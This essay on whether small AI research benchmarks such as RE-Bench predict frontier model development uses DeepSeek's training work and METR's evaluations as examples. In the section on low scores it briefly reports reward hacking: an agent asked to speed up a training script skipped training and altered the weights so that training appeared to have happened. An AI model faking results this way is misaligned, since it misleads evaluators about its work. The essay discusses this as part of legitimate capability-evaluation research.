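# The gap between small-scale research tasks and frontier-scale AI development

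## What research benchmarks test and what frontier development involves

AI research benchmarks are sets of problems that test how well AI systems can do machine-learning research on their own. A typical problem runs on one processor, takes a day or less and ends in a score. Frontier development is the research and engineering that a leading developer does to build its most capable general-purpose models. A single frontier project can use tens of thousands of processors for months and involve hundreds of people.

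Much of the interest in research benchmarks is in what they imply about frontier development. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR, points out that several developers and governments want early warning of AI systems that could automate frontier development, so that they can put safeguards in place first. Small-scale research tasks can give that warning only if success on them predicts success at frontier development.

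### Models, chips and agents

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets these numbers in a series of steps. In each step, the model makes predictions about its training data, and an algorithm computes the loss, a measure of how wrong they were, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A long run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Pre-training is the first stage, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous collection of text and other material. Post-training refines the result with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference means using the trained model, for instance to answer a question.

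The calculations run on GPUs, chips that do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel. A node is one server, usually with four to eight GPUs. Pre-training a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the length of these runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Work on this scale requires distributed training, in which the developer divides one model and its data among many GPUs that must exchange results at every step. A slow connection or a faulty chip can therefore delay all the GPUs.

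An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, launch an experiment, read the results and choose what to do next. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, such as Claude Code or Codex. Many writers use "scaffold" to mean roughly the same thing, but *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the agent's strategy for searching for solutions and "harness" for the system that runs the agent.

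### A small-scale research task from the inside

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) presents a benchmark built from published research. Each of its five tasks starts from a machine-learning paper that a major conference singled out in 2025. The benchmark's designers took the code, removed the paper's new method and kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison. The agent has to devise its own method that beats the older ones. The agent does not see the paper's published result, which marks roughly what a human expert achieved.

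One task concerns tokenization, the step that cuts text into the pieces a language model reads. The agent must find a better tokenization method for materials science texts. Its workspace contains code that loads the datasets, working versions of the existing methods, a page describing the goal and the limits, and a results table with blanks for the new method. The task has twelve sub-tasks, such as picking out named entities or classifying the relations between them. A script scores each one by F1, which falls when a system misses correct items or reports wrong ones. The agent can run the script at any time. It has 12 hours and $10 of calls to the language model that drives it.

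The agent may also search the literature and the web and download other models, although the designers blocked 160 addresses that could reveal the answer. The agent works on a single GPU. Before using a task, the designers restored the deleted method and checked that it reproduced the paper's scores, which is good evidence that the task can be solved with the materials provided.

The designers' choice of papers affects what the results can mean. They started with 1,387 candidates. An automated filter removed surveys, theoretical work, papers without public code or data, and papers that needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. The designers then picked five of the remaining 90 by hand, using criteria that included objective scoring and experiments that finish in a reasonable time. These rules are sensible for a test that other laboratories can repeat, but they exclude research that needs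 many GPUs or a company's private code, and research where part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure.

Other benchmarks use different setups but are also small in scale. Lupidi and colleagues give the agent a problem, a dataset and a metric but no starting code, and allow 24 hours on one GPU. Wijk and colleagues provide one to six GPUs and compare agents with human experts who had eight hours. They acknowledge that their tasks are smaller in scope than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops.

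### One idea on its way into a frontier model

Outsiders know little about how most leading models are developed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is more open than most, and two of its publications let readers follow a single idea from trial runs to a released model. That model was close to the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

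A language model passes its input through dozens of layers. A residual connection carries each layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output, so a signal can cross the whole stack intact. A published method called hyper-connections widens this path into several parallel streams and lets the model learn how to mix them. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried the method with four streams, and the loss of a 27-billion-parameter model suddenly jumped at around training step 12,000.

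They traced the jump to the mixing of the streams. At each layer the model multiplies the streams by a small matrix of learned numbers, so a signal that crosses many layers is multiplied by the product of all these matrices. That product was unconstrained, and at its worst it amplified the signal about 3,000 times. They fixed this by forcing every matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means it has no negative entries and each row and each column adds up to one. Such a matrix cannot enlarge the overall signal. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the same limit holds across any number of layers. In practice the model only approximates this form, by rescaling rows and columns 20 times, and the largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

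The faulty version finished training and beat the ordinary design on all eight benchmarks that the team reported. A grader that saw only the final scores would have preferred it, and the instability would have gone unnoticed until it caused problems in a larger run.

Xie and colleagues then tested whether the benefit lasts as models grow. They trained versions with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion, and another 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The advantage over the ordinary design shrank only slightly with size. They also report that larger in-house training runs confirmed the result.

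Using four streams also slows training. It roughly quadruples the traffic between the GPU's processing units and its memory, and between GPUs that hold successive parts of the model. Training on a single GPU involves none of the second kind of traffic. To limit the slowdown from both, the team wrote new kernels, the low-level programs that run on a GPU, had the system recompute some intermediate results instead of storing them, and changed how GPUs schedule communication during computation. With these changes, the method added 6.7% to training time.

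DeepSeek then adopted it for its next flagship model, together with a new attention mechanism and a different algorithm for updating the parameters. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepSeek-V4*, "To minimize risk, we retained many preliminarily validated components and tricks". This made the architecture rather complicated, and they put off working out which parts are essential until future versions.

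Fitting the idea into the shared software raised problems that had little to do with its merits. DeepSeek wanted training to be reproducible to the last bit, so that engineers could repeat a failure exactly and look for its cause. One small matrix multiplication in the new connections made this difficult. The fast method for it splits a sum into parts, and a simple implementation adds the parts in varying order, which changes the rounding. The engineers had to write a separate step that always adds them in the same order.

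The large run produced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about sixty times as many as the biggest trial model for which Xie and colleagues give results, though only 49 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The loss spiked repeatedly during training, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only temporarily. The team linked the spikes to extreme values in the part of the network that sends each token to specialised sub-networks, and found two remedies. One caps the extreme values. The other uses a slightly older copy of the parameters to decide the routing, which adds about 20% to the running time, so an automatic monitor switches it on only after a spike. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, nobody yet understands well why either remedy works.

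OpenAI's staff have described something similar for GPT-4.5, a large model the company released in 2025. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote them as saying they had "a number of very large de-risking runs", but the main run still performed far below prediction at first. The team repaired and optimised it as it ran, and the estimated time to completion fell from about two years to a tolerable length.

After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do. DeepSeek evaluated this model with public benchmarks, coding tasks from its own engineers and blind human judgements of office work, and released it as a preview with downloadable weights. The paper on the connections has 20 authors, while the paper on the finished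 model lists 270 people under research and engineering alone.

### Where the computing power goes

The available figures suggest that the large training run uses only a minority of a developer's computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final training runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

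These estimates are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The estimates also measure spending, not computation. Experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a higher share of computation than of spending. OpenAI's budget has also grown since then. Epoch AI estimates the company's commitments for computing of all kinds in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

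Experiments, which the benchmarks test, account for most of the spending. But the figures do not separate a trial on one GPU from a practice run on thousands, so they do not show how much goes to experiments as small as those in the benchmarks. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on the category that includes both.

The main differences between the two settings are these:

| | Small-scale research task | Frontier development |
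|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One GPU, sometimes a full node | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for pre-training |
| Codebase | One tidy repository, or no starting code | Connected systems for training, GPU kernels, reinforcement learning and inference |
| Clarity of the goal | A score fixed in advance | Quality, stability, speed and cost, with trade-offs that people have to settle |
| Delay before feedback | Minutes to hours | Hours for a small experiment, weeks or months for a large run |
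| Cost of a mistake | Part of a day on one GPU and a few dollars in model fees | Lost time on a whole cluster, in projects that cost hundreds of millions of dollars |
| People involved | Nobody besides the agent | 270 researchers and engineers in the case of *DeepSeek-V4* |

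## The view that small tasks are a good guide

People who treat small-scale research tasks as a good guide accept that frontier development is larger and messier, but they think the two have enough in common that progress on small tasks predicts progress at the frontier. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, came to this view "reluctantly" after looking at the public evidence.

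That evidence includes results on small tasks, and The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* lists several that Clark relies on. The best score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers, was 95.5%. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model tries to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speed-up rose from 2.9× in May 2025 to 52× in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Agents did less well at fine-tuning other models, where the best scored about half as high as humans.

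### Shared skills and small experiments

Research at any scale involves finding faults, designing experiments and interpreting the results. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR described its AI research tasks as "structurally similar" to the problems of frontier development, with a twist in each task that rules out the textbook solution. In one, the participant has to build a language model without division or exponentiation. No developer works under that restriction, but standard components depend on these operations, so the participant has to understand what each component is for and invent a substitute.

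Records of agents at work give the argument some support. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* contains four research tasks, one of which is to improve a 35-billion-parameter model at financial research. Claude Opus 5 noticed that the model left out a required argument in about 84% of its early retrieval calls, and wrote training examples aimed at that error. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two variants, found that they used tools better but did not give better answers, and rejected both. Engineers who post-train a frontier model have to make similar judgements.

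Research skill evidently transfers imperfectly even between tasks of similar size. If one general skill explained most of the results in the *Vals RSI Index*, models would rank similarly on every task, but they often do not. Claude Opus 4.5 came last of 27 models at training a small language model and sixth at improving the harness of an AI grader. GPT-6 Astra came fifth at the training task and twenty-first at the harness task. The harness scores are noisy, but those of these two models differed by more than ten percentage points.

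In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein accepts that tests of software and AI research may overstate what models can do elsewhere, because developers concentrate their training on these fields. He adds that if the training methods are general, developers should find it fairly easy to extend them to other fields. This concern matters less for frontier development, which is itself software and AI research, but developers may still favour the parts of it that a program can score.

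Another argument is that a small task can be a sample of the real job, because developers already try ideas on small models first, as DeepSeek did with its new connections. Developers also fit scaling laws, curves that predict a model's loss from its size, data or training compute. Neev Parikh, one of the researchers behind RE-Bench, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* that frontier laboratories do such work "all the time", because they cannot repeat a large run to find the best settings.

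This is a strong argument for including small experiments in any test of frontier ability. However, "small" covers a wide range. Two of the RE-Bench tasks use models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with at most 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek's trial models were much larger, with 3 to 27 billion. How reliably small results extrapolate is a separate question.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, METR's comparison of agents with human experts, has seven tasks:

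| Task | What the participant has to do | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | Write a fast GPU program for a given function | Running time |
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Speed up a fine-tuning script without changing its behaviour | Running time |
| Scaling-law experiment | Predict the best settings and the loss for a training run larger than any the rules allow | Quality of the prediction |
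| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without several common operations | Loss |
| Fix embedding | Repair a model whose internal representations of words are in the wrong order | Loss |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Improve a small model's answers by reinforcement learning | How often a larger model prefers its answers |
| Scaffolding for Rust | Build a harness that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems | Success on the problems |

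METR recruited its experts from professional contacts, graduate students and applicants for its engineering jobs. It gave them tasks that suited their backgrounds, and most attempted only one. Experts and agents started from the same working solution on the same hardware. The experts could use the internet and language models.

To make the tasks comparable, METR converted each result into a normalised score:

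normalised score = (result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

The starting result comes from the solution that every participant receives. The reference result comes from the task's designer, who spent several days, sometimes about a week, on a solution. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting result, 1 means matching the designer's result, and higher scores are possible. The designers deliberately left some easy improvements to find, so going from 0 to 0.5 takes less skill than going from 0.5 to 1.

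The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Wijk and colleagues report that 82% of them scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

METR compared the two groups at several time budgets. An agent could split its budget into independent attempts and keep the best result. METR scored the experts in a similar way for budgets above eight hours. No expert spent 32 hours on a task; the human score at 32 hours is the best result from four experts who each worked for eight hours, averaged over many random selections of four.

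With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The pattern reflects how the experts and agents worked. Experts spent much of the first two hours reading and planning, and produced few results until later. Agents wrote a solution within minutes but then tended to repeat the same approach, so many short attempts worked much better than one long one. They submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these were no better than the starting point, but a few were excellent, and on the kernel task both models beat all nine experts. Model fees for an eight-hour run averaged $123, about a fifteenth of what METR paid an expert.

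An agent can start afresh and keep its best result only if it can see its score and reset the environment. METR raised the possibility in a talk that this is "cheating", because most real tasks allow neither. The agents' results at longer budgets therefore overstate how well they would do on work without a reliable score.

### Scores since 2024

Humans have largely lost their lead on these tasks. METR later included them among the hardest in its time-horizon suite. It uses the suite to estimate the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. METR's public logs list each run on the tasks of Wijk and colleagues as a pass or a fail. The pass rate was 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, also a recent model, passed only 25% of the time.

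Google DeepMind uses five of the seven tasks in its own safety testing, with a budget of 32 hours divided into 16 attempts. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average normalised score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for its successor three months later. The newer model cut the running time of the fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

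Later models have also done well on similar tasks. One task in the *Vals RSI Index* gives an agent 24 hours and one GPU to improve a program that trains a small language model. The score is in bits per byte, and a lower score means better predictions. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.823, and two other models also beat the published human result of 0.85. The human result dates from 2019 and used a different setup, so beating it does not show that the agents outperform today's experts.

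The post-training task uses more hardware, sixteen GPUs for 30 hours, and the results were much worse. Only seven of the 27 models improved the system they received. The best raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 44.5%, compared with a reference score of 59.4% set by another company's frontier model. That is a demanding target for a model of this size, but it is harder to explain why the other 20 failed to improve on the starting point.

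### What a low score rules out

The early-warning argument depends only on small tasks being easier than frontier development and requiring some of the same abilities. Wijk and colleagues reason that agents that do significantly worse than experts under equal conditions probably cannot automate the experts' research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls RE-Bench a "leading indicator" on similar grounds. The benchmark covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

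On this reasoning, failing a small test is stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of agents capable of frontier development would pass, and that half of the incapable ones would too. A failure would then multiply the odds that an agent is incapable by 10 (50% divided by 5%), while a pass would multiply the odds that it is capable by only 1.9 (95% divided by 50%).

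In a METR talk, the speaker was fairly relaxed about models that achieve less than a person can in a day, or probably even in weeks. If a model scored highly, METR would investigate whether it was generally able or just unusually good at these tasks. High scores can be misleading. One agent, asked to make a training script faster, skipped the training and slightly altered the model's weights to make it look as if training had taken place.

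The argument also depends on what counts as a low score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 1.27 was above the human reference, but Google DeepMind reported that it was still below the alert threshold. A threshold that high may be reasonable, because the capability in question is automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. But a model that beats the reference solutions is not doing "significantly worse" than experts in any obvious sense, so the conclusion that it cannot automate their work needs other support.

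A warning must also arrive in time. Google DeepMind leaves a safety buffer below the dangerous level. If a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach that level. The buffer has to be wider than the largest jump between tests, which can be large. In METR's logs, the score rose from 62% to 97% between two successive versions of Claude Opus. Once leading models pass nearly every time, the original tasks can give no further warning, and evaluators need harder ones.

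### Agents that fail the test and still help

RE-Bench compares an agent with an expert it might replace. Google DeepMind also concluded from its results that Gemini 3 Pro could not yet substantially accelerate AI progress, since the model was below the warning threshold for automation. This inference is weaker, because an agent that cannot replace a researcher may still make researchers faster. METR's speaker allowed for this, suggesting that people could build enough software around the models to "get a lot of boost even when models quite often just destroy things".

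The kernel task shows how this could happen. Most of the agents' submissions across RE-Bench were worthless, but their best kernels beat every expert's. A developer with a reliable test for speed and correctness can discard the failures and use the one good result. Such results have practical value, since DeepSeek needed new kernels to make its connections efficient enough to use.

A low score can also reflect a poor harness. In RE-Bench, o1-preview did much better in a harness that explores several versions of a program, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better in METR's simpler one. When asked how METR could be sure that a low score was not due to weak preparation, one speaker answered, "Basically we can't." Evaluators can find crude problems by reading the logs, such as a model that refuses the task or submits too early, but they can't tell from the logs how much a developer's skilled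 team could gain from weeks of tuning.

A developer's environment can also make things harder. Parikh points out that repeated attempts don't work when actions are difficult to reverse or there is no score for choosing the best attempt. Each attempt also uses computing power, which is practical on a few GPUs but not in a training run on thousands. Unreliable agents should therefore help most with kernels and small experiments, and least with large runs. A low score is still good evidence that an agent could not carry out frontier development alone, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect on the pace of development.

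### Predictions about frontier development

If small tasks are a good guide, most frontier research should break into pieces that resemble them, and joining the pieces should add little difficulty. Models that improve on small tasks should also get better at working in large codebases, handling distributed training and diagnosing failed runs, perhaps after a delay while developers give them suitable tools and access. Agents that choose good experiments on one GPU should also be good at choosing which ideas deserve a large run. Coordinating with people may slow agents down, but it should not change which models are most useful.

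The early-warning argument makes the narrower prediction that high scores on small tasks should appear before AI greatly accelerates a developer's progress. If agents passed every small test but still failed on large systems, that would count against forecasts like Clark's but not against this argument, in which success on small tasks is not proof of success on large ones. It would count against the argument if AI sharply sped up a developer's progress while the developer's models, though well prepared for the tests, still scored badly on them.

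## The view that small tasks miss what matters

Critics of small-scale research tasks accept that agents have become much better at them, but doubt that frontier development is a larger version of the same work. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert expects agents to do well at optimising single metrics, but regards handling many metrics at once as "a very different skill set". He says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

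Lambert compares language models to AutoML, which searched automatically for better network designs and settings. AutoML drew great enthusiasm between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job. He expects language models to achieve more, though not enough to replace top researchers soon. The comparison has limits, because agents can write code and interpret unexpected results, which AutoML systems could not do.

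The argument that frontier-scale AI development differs in kind from small research tasks rests on how benchmark tasks are chosen, what they all leave out, and what happens when several difficulties occur together.

### Selection

Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can score quickly, and developers want the same for reinforcement learning. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who can specify a task precisely enough for a benchmark can also optimise a model for it. Some leading evaluation platforms are also used for training. Scores may therefore rise fastest on the tasks that least resemble real work, even if no test question leaks into the training data.

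Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), shares this worry. He explains that a gradable task will overstate real-world performance unless it is more realistic than the tasks AI developers use for training, "which is hard". He adds that benchmark designers mostly build tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. This choice also makes progress look faster, because problems likely to stay out of reach for a decade are rarely included.

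Easy checking also helps agents while they work. An agent can write its own tests, try a change, run the tests and repeat, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas is around 20 times as long as on METR's suite. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thinks it is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. These estimates imply that the time horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on the easiest work to check as on ordinary work at a developer. They are one forecaster's judgements, based partly on his own trials, but METR has reported a similar divide. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents at AI companies completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress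 was easy to verify, and did significantly worse on other projects.

What happens next depends on the cause of the divide. A LessWrong commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suspects that agents do well on the largest of these projects mainly because the projects are easy to split up and delegate. If so, more reinforcement learning will help less with work that is hard to hand to a big team with little context. If training is instead the main cause, developers could close much of the gap by building training tasks for the neglected work.

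Some evidence suggests that training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game the group keeps secret, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. Models also rebuild programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI considers it unclear how far this extends, especially to tasks that are hard to verify.

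Frontier development includes many such tasks, as DeepSeek's high-scoring but unstable connections showed. In everyday software work, too, a maintainer may reject a patch that passes every test.

### Omission

If no task in a benchmark requires a skill, agents can lack it and still get full marks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, makes this criticism using a list of task features that METR itself published in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's tasks are all scored automatically and involve no other agents. Few limit resources tightly or penalize a single mistake, and the environment typically doesn't change unless the agent changes it.

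A developer can afford only a few large training runs. A mistake in one can hold up a whole cluster, and chips fail and colleagues change shared code while it is under way. On a one-GPU task, however, an agent that is careless about irreversible errors loses at most a few hours, so its score may barely drop.

METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. Current models are far stronger, so the figure is out of date.

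Small tasks also omit some skills that are harder to list. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, one of the creators of Google Docs, compares two of his projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months and could keep the whole system in their heads. His next company, Scalyr, analysed huge volumes of log data and took roughly 100 person-years of work. Its senior engineers had to find a pattern in a month of operational faults, then find one safe change that would eliminate the whole category. They learned to do this over years of working with that system. The small project never required this skill, and nobody would write it on a to-do list, where a benchmark designer would look for tasks.

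Every test is a simplification, and Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks people should therefore claim less based on test results. On Epoch AI's podcast, he argued that a high score shows that a model can do tasks like those in the benchmark, and that people are wrong to expect more. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shows whether a model can answer self-contained questions at graduate level, but it was never meant to show how much the model would help a working scientist.

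His colleague Tom Adamczewski was less satisfied. In 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than such models did. He admitted that he had been naive, but he also sees a pattern in which designers try to test a broad ability, models master the test, and the practical effect is smaller than expected. He suspects that long, complicated work may be inherently difficult to test.

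Burnham's rule is sound. It supports the claim that agents can run self-contained experiments on one GPU, but it leaves open what this implies for a frontier model, which is what makes research benchmarks interesting to forecasters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly says that benchmark scores can show that AI is getting closer to automating research, but may not show how far away that is.

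Benchmarks also leave out things that would help agents. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent may fail because of a rate limit or a badly designed web page, which a person could quickly deal with. Evaluators who run hundreds of attempts cannot spend thousands of dollars on each, but a developer could spend that much on one important result. Listing what benchmarks leave out is therefore not enough to show that their scores are too high.

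### Interaction

Burnham also suggests adding realism in steps, moving from day-long tasks to week-long projects and accepting case studies where large samples cost too much. Evaluators could test agents on large codebases, then on distributed training, then on tasks where mistakes are expensive. However, an agent might pass each of these tests and still fail at work that involves all three.

Part of this is arithmetic. If a project has *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the project with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step project 36% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents often satisfy most of the constraints in a planning task but rarely produce a plan that satisfies all of them, which multiplying the probabilities could partly explain.

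The interaction argument is stronger. It is that agents complete the whole task less often than we would expect from multiplying their success rates on the separate parts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* suggests one mechanism, which is that agents are poor at noticing and undoing an early error, so later steps build on it and the chance of failure at each step rises as the work goes on.

In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although benchmark scores were rising fast. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, METR's Joel Becker (2025) offers several possible reasons. One is that subtasks can depend on each other. If an agent does the first half of a job faster than a person could but can't do the second, the person has to work out how the first half was done before continuing, and may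 save time by doing both. Newman makes a similar point about learning: each subtask helps an engineer understand the system slightly better, and many small insights may eventually change the whole approach. An agent that forgets everything after its subtask contributes none of these insights, although a harness that keeps good notes could recover some.

In one frontier example, DeepSeek had trouble making its new connections compatible with exactly repeatable training. Testing either goal alone would have missed the problem.

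Interaction also makes it harder to add realism step by step, because evaluators have to test features in combination. Eight realistic features can form 28 pairs and 256 combinations, and evaluators could build only a few of these at full scale. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) presents a less demanding design. It joins more and more subtasks together and counts the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, including those for switching between subtasks and checking them against one another. Evaluators could then compare the success rate on each combination with the product of the success rates on its separate subtasks, and treat a shortfall as evidence of interaction. The design is less suited to difficulties that depend on scale, such as a fault that appears only on thousands of chips.

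### A lag or a barrier

Even if all three arguments are right, small tasks could still be useful for forecasting. Agents might reach a given level on frontier work some months after they reach it on small tasks (a lag), or they might stop improving at frontier work while their scores on small tasks keep rising (a barrier). In an intermediate case, agents would improve at both but more slowly at frontier work, so the gap would widen.

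A lag has a simple formula. If ability doubles every *d* months in both settings, and ability on realistic work is lower by a factor of *k*, then

lag = *d* × log₂ *k*

Greenblatt puts the gap between METR's suite and companies' internal tasks at a factor of two or three, and says time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, which gives a lag of 3.5 to 5.5 months. He thinks the gap is not growing rapidly. If ability instead doubled every four months on small tasks and every eight on frontier work, the gap would grow almost threefold a year, and forecasts from small tasks would become steadily worse. Greenblatt believes taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skills, so the gap may be widening for the decisions that matter most before a large run.

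People who defend METR's trend usually assume that the gap between its tasks and real work is constant. Kwa puts more weight on the slope than on the time horizon of any single model. Witkin replies that the errors are not constant. Some tasks have public solutions that models may have memorised. On problems from METR's codebase, contractors who did not know the code took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers. If METR overestimates the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, progress looks faster than it is.

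Witkin is right in principle, but the effect on the slope is probably modest. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. Suppose the shortest times are accurate, the longest are ten times too high, and the error grows evenly on a logarithmic scale in between. The true range is then a factor of 1,000, and a doubling time of seven months becomes a little over nine months.

A larger problem is that the trend may not hold for work unlike METR's tasks. *The length of horizons*, a LessWrong post, quotes METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but improve at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. This suggests that agents will reach a given level of performance later on messy tasks than on clean ones. The post objects that METR has no very messy tasks. Its original tasks averaged about 3.7 out of 16 for messiness, while writing a good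 research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The most direct test so far is in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), whose benchmark has a model design experiments and a fixed coding agent run them on one GPU. The model's compute multiplier is the computing power a human expert needs to reach a given score, divided by what the model needs. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the test on four tasks without telling the models how they would be scored, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

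On the harder version, both models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, and the newer model kept its lead. Multipliers on this benchmark have recently doubled every three months, so the drop corresponds to a lag of three to four months. This result is encouraging for forecasters but far from conclusive, because neither drop was statistically significant, two models cannot establish a trend, and the harder version still did not include large-scale training or collaboration with other people.

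Pass-or-fail scoring can make a task that models are gradually getting better at look like one they cannot do. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce the same AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. But when the author counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met, models had been improving since GPT-3.5. Repeated failures on realistic work are therefore weak evidence of a barrier to progress unless the scoring gives partial credit. Partial credit was possible here because the experiment had a known solution, which open research questions lack.

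A better test would give several generations of models the same problem with and without one feature of frontier work, and then with several features at once. If scores on the two versions rose in parallel, the gap would be a lag. If scores on the realistic version stayed flat for several generations, even with partial credit, that would suggest a barrier. The barrier might be temporary, because developers may not have trained models for that kind of work. The case for a lasting barrier would be strong only if scores stayed flat after developers had trained models for the work and given them suitable tools and access.

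## The view that one should measure the developer's progress directly

The first two views disagree about what scores on small tasks mean for frontier development, while a third group of researchers prefers to measure the developer's progress directly. If AI is speeding up frontier development, the developer's models should be improving faster than they used to, whatever agents score on a test. The measured pace already includes the effects of faulty chips, tangled codebases and the scarcity of large runs, so researchers don't need to study these separately.

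The approach involves two easily confused quantities. Overall acceleration is how many times faster a developer's models improve than in an earlier reference period. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers get their own work done with AI. Labour uplift is normally larger, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for their experiments to run.

### Why the approach gained ground

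Tests of research ability were becoming too easy for AI models. Anthropic reported in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model, that models scored near the maximum on all its tests of AI research ability. Understanding AI explains that Claude Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability.

METR has since relied more on developers' own data. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, it mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. METR ran only a few tasks of its own.

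Anthropic's safety policy also created a demand for this kind of measurement. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and no score on a research task can show whether either of its two conditions is met. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists these conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from more computing power or other inputs.

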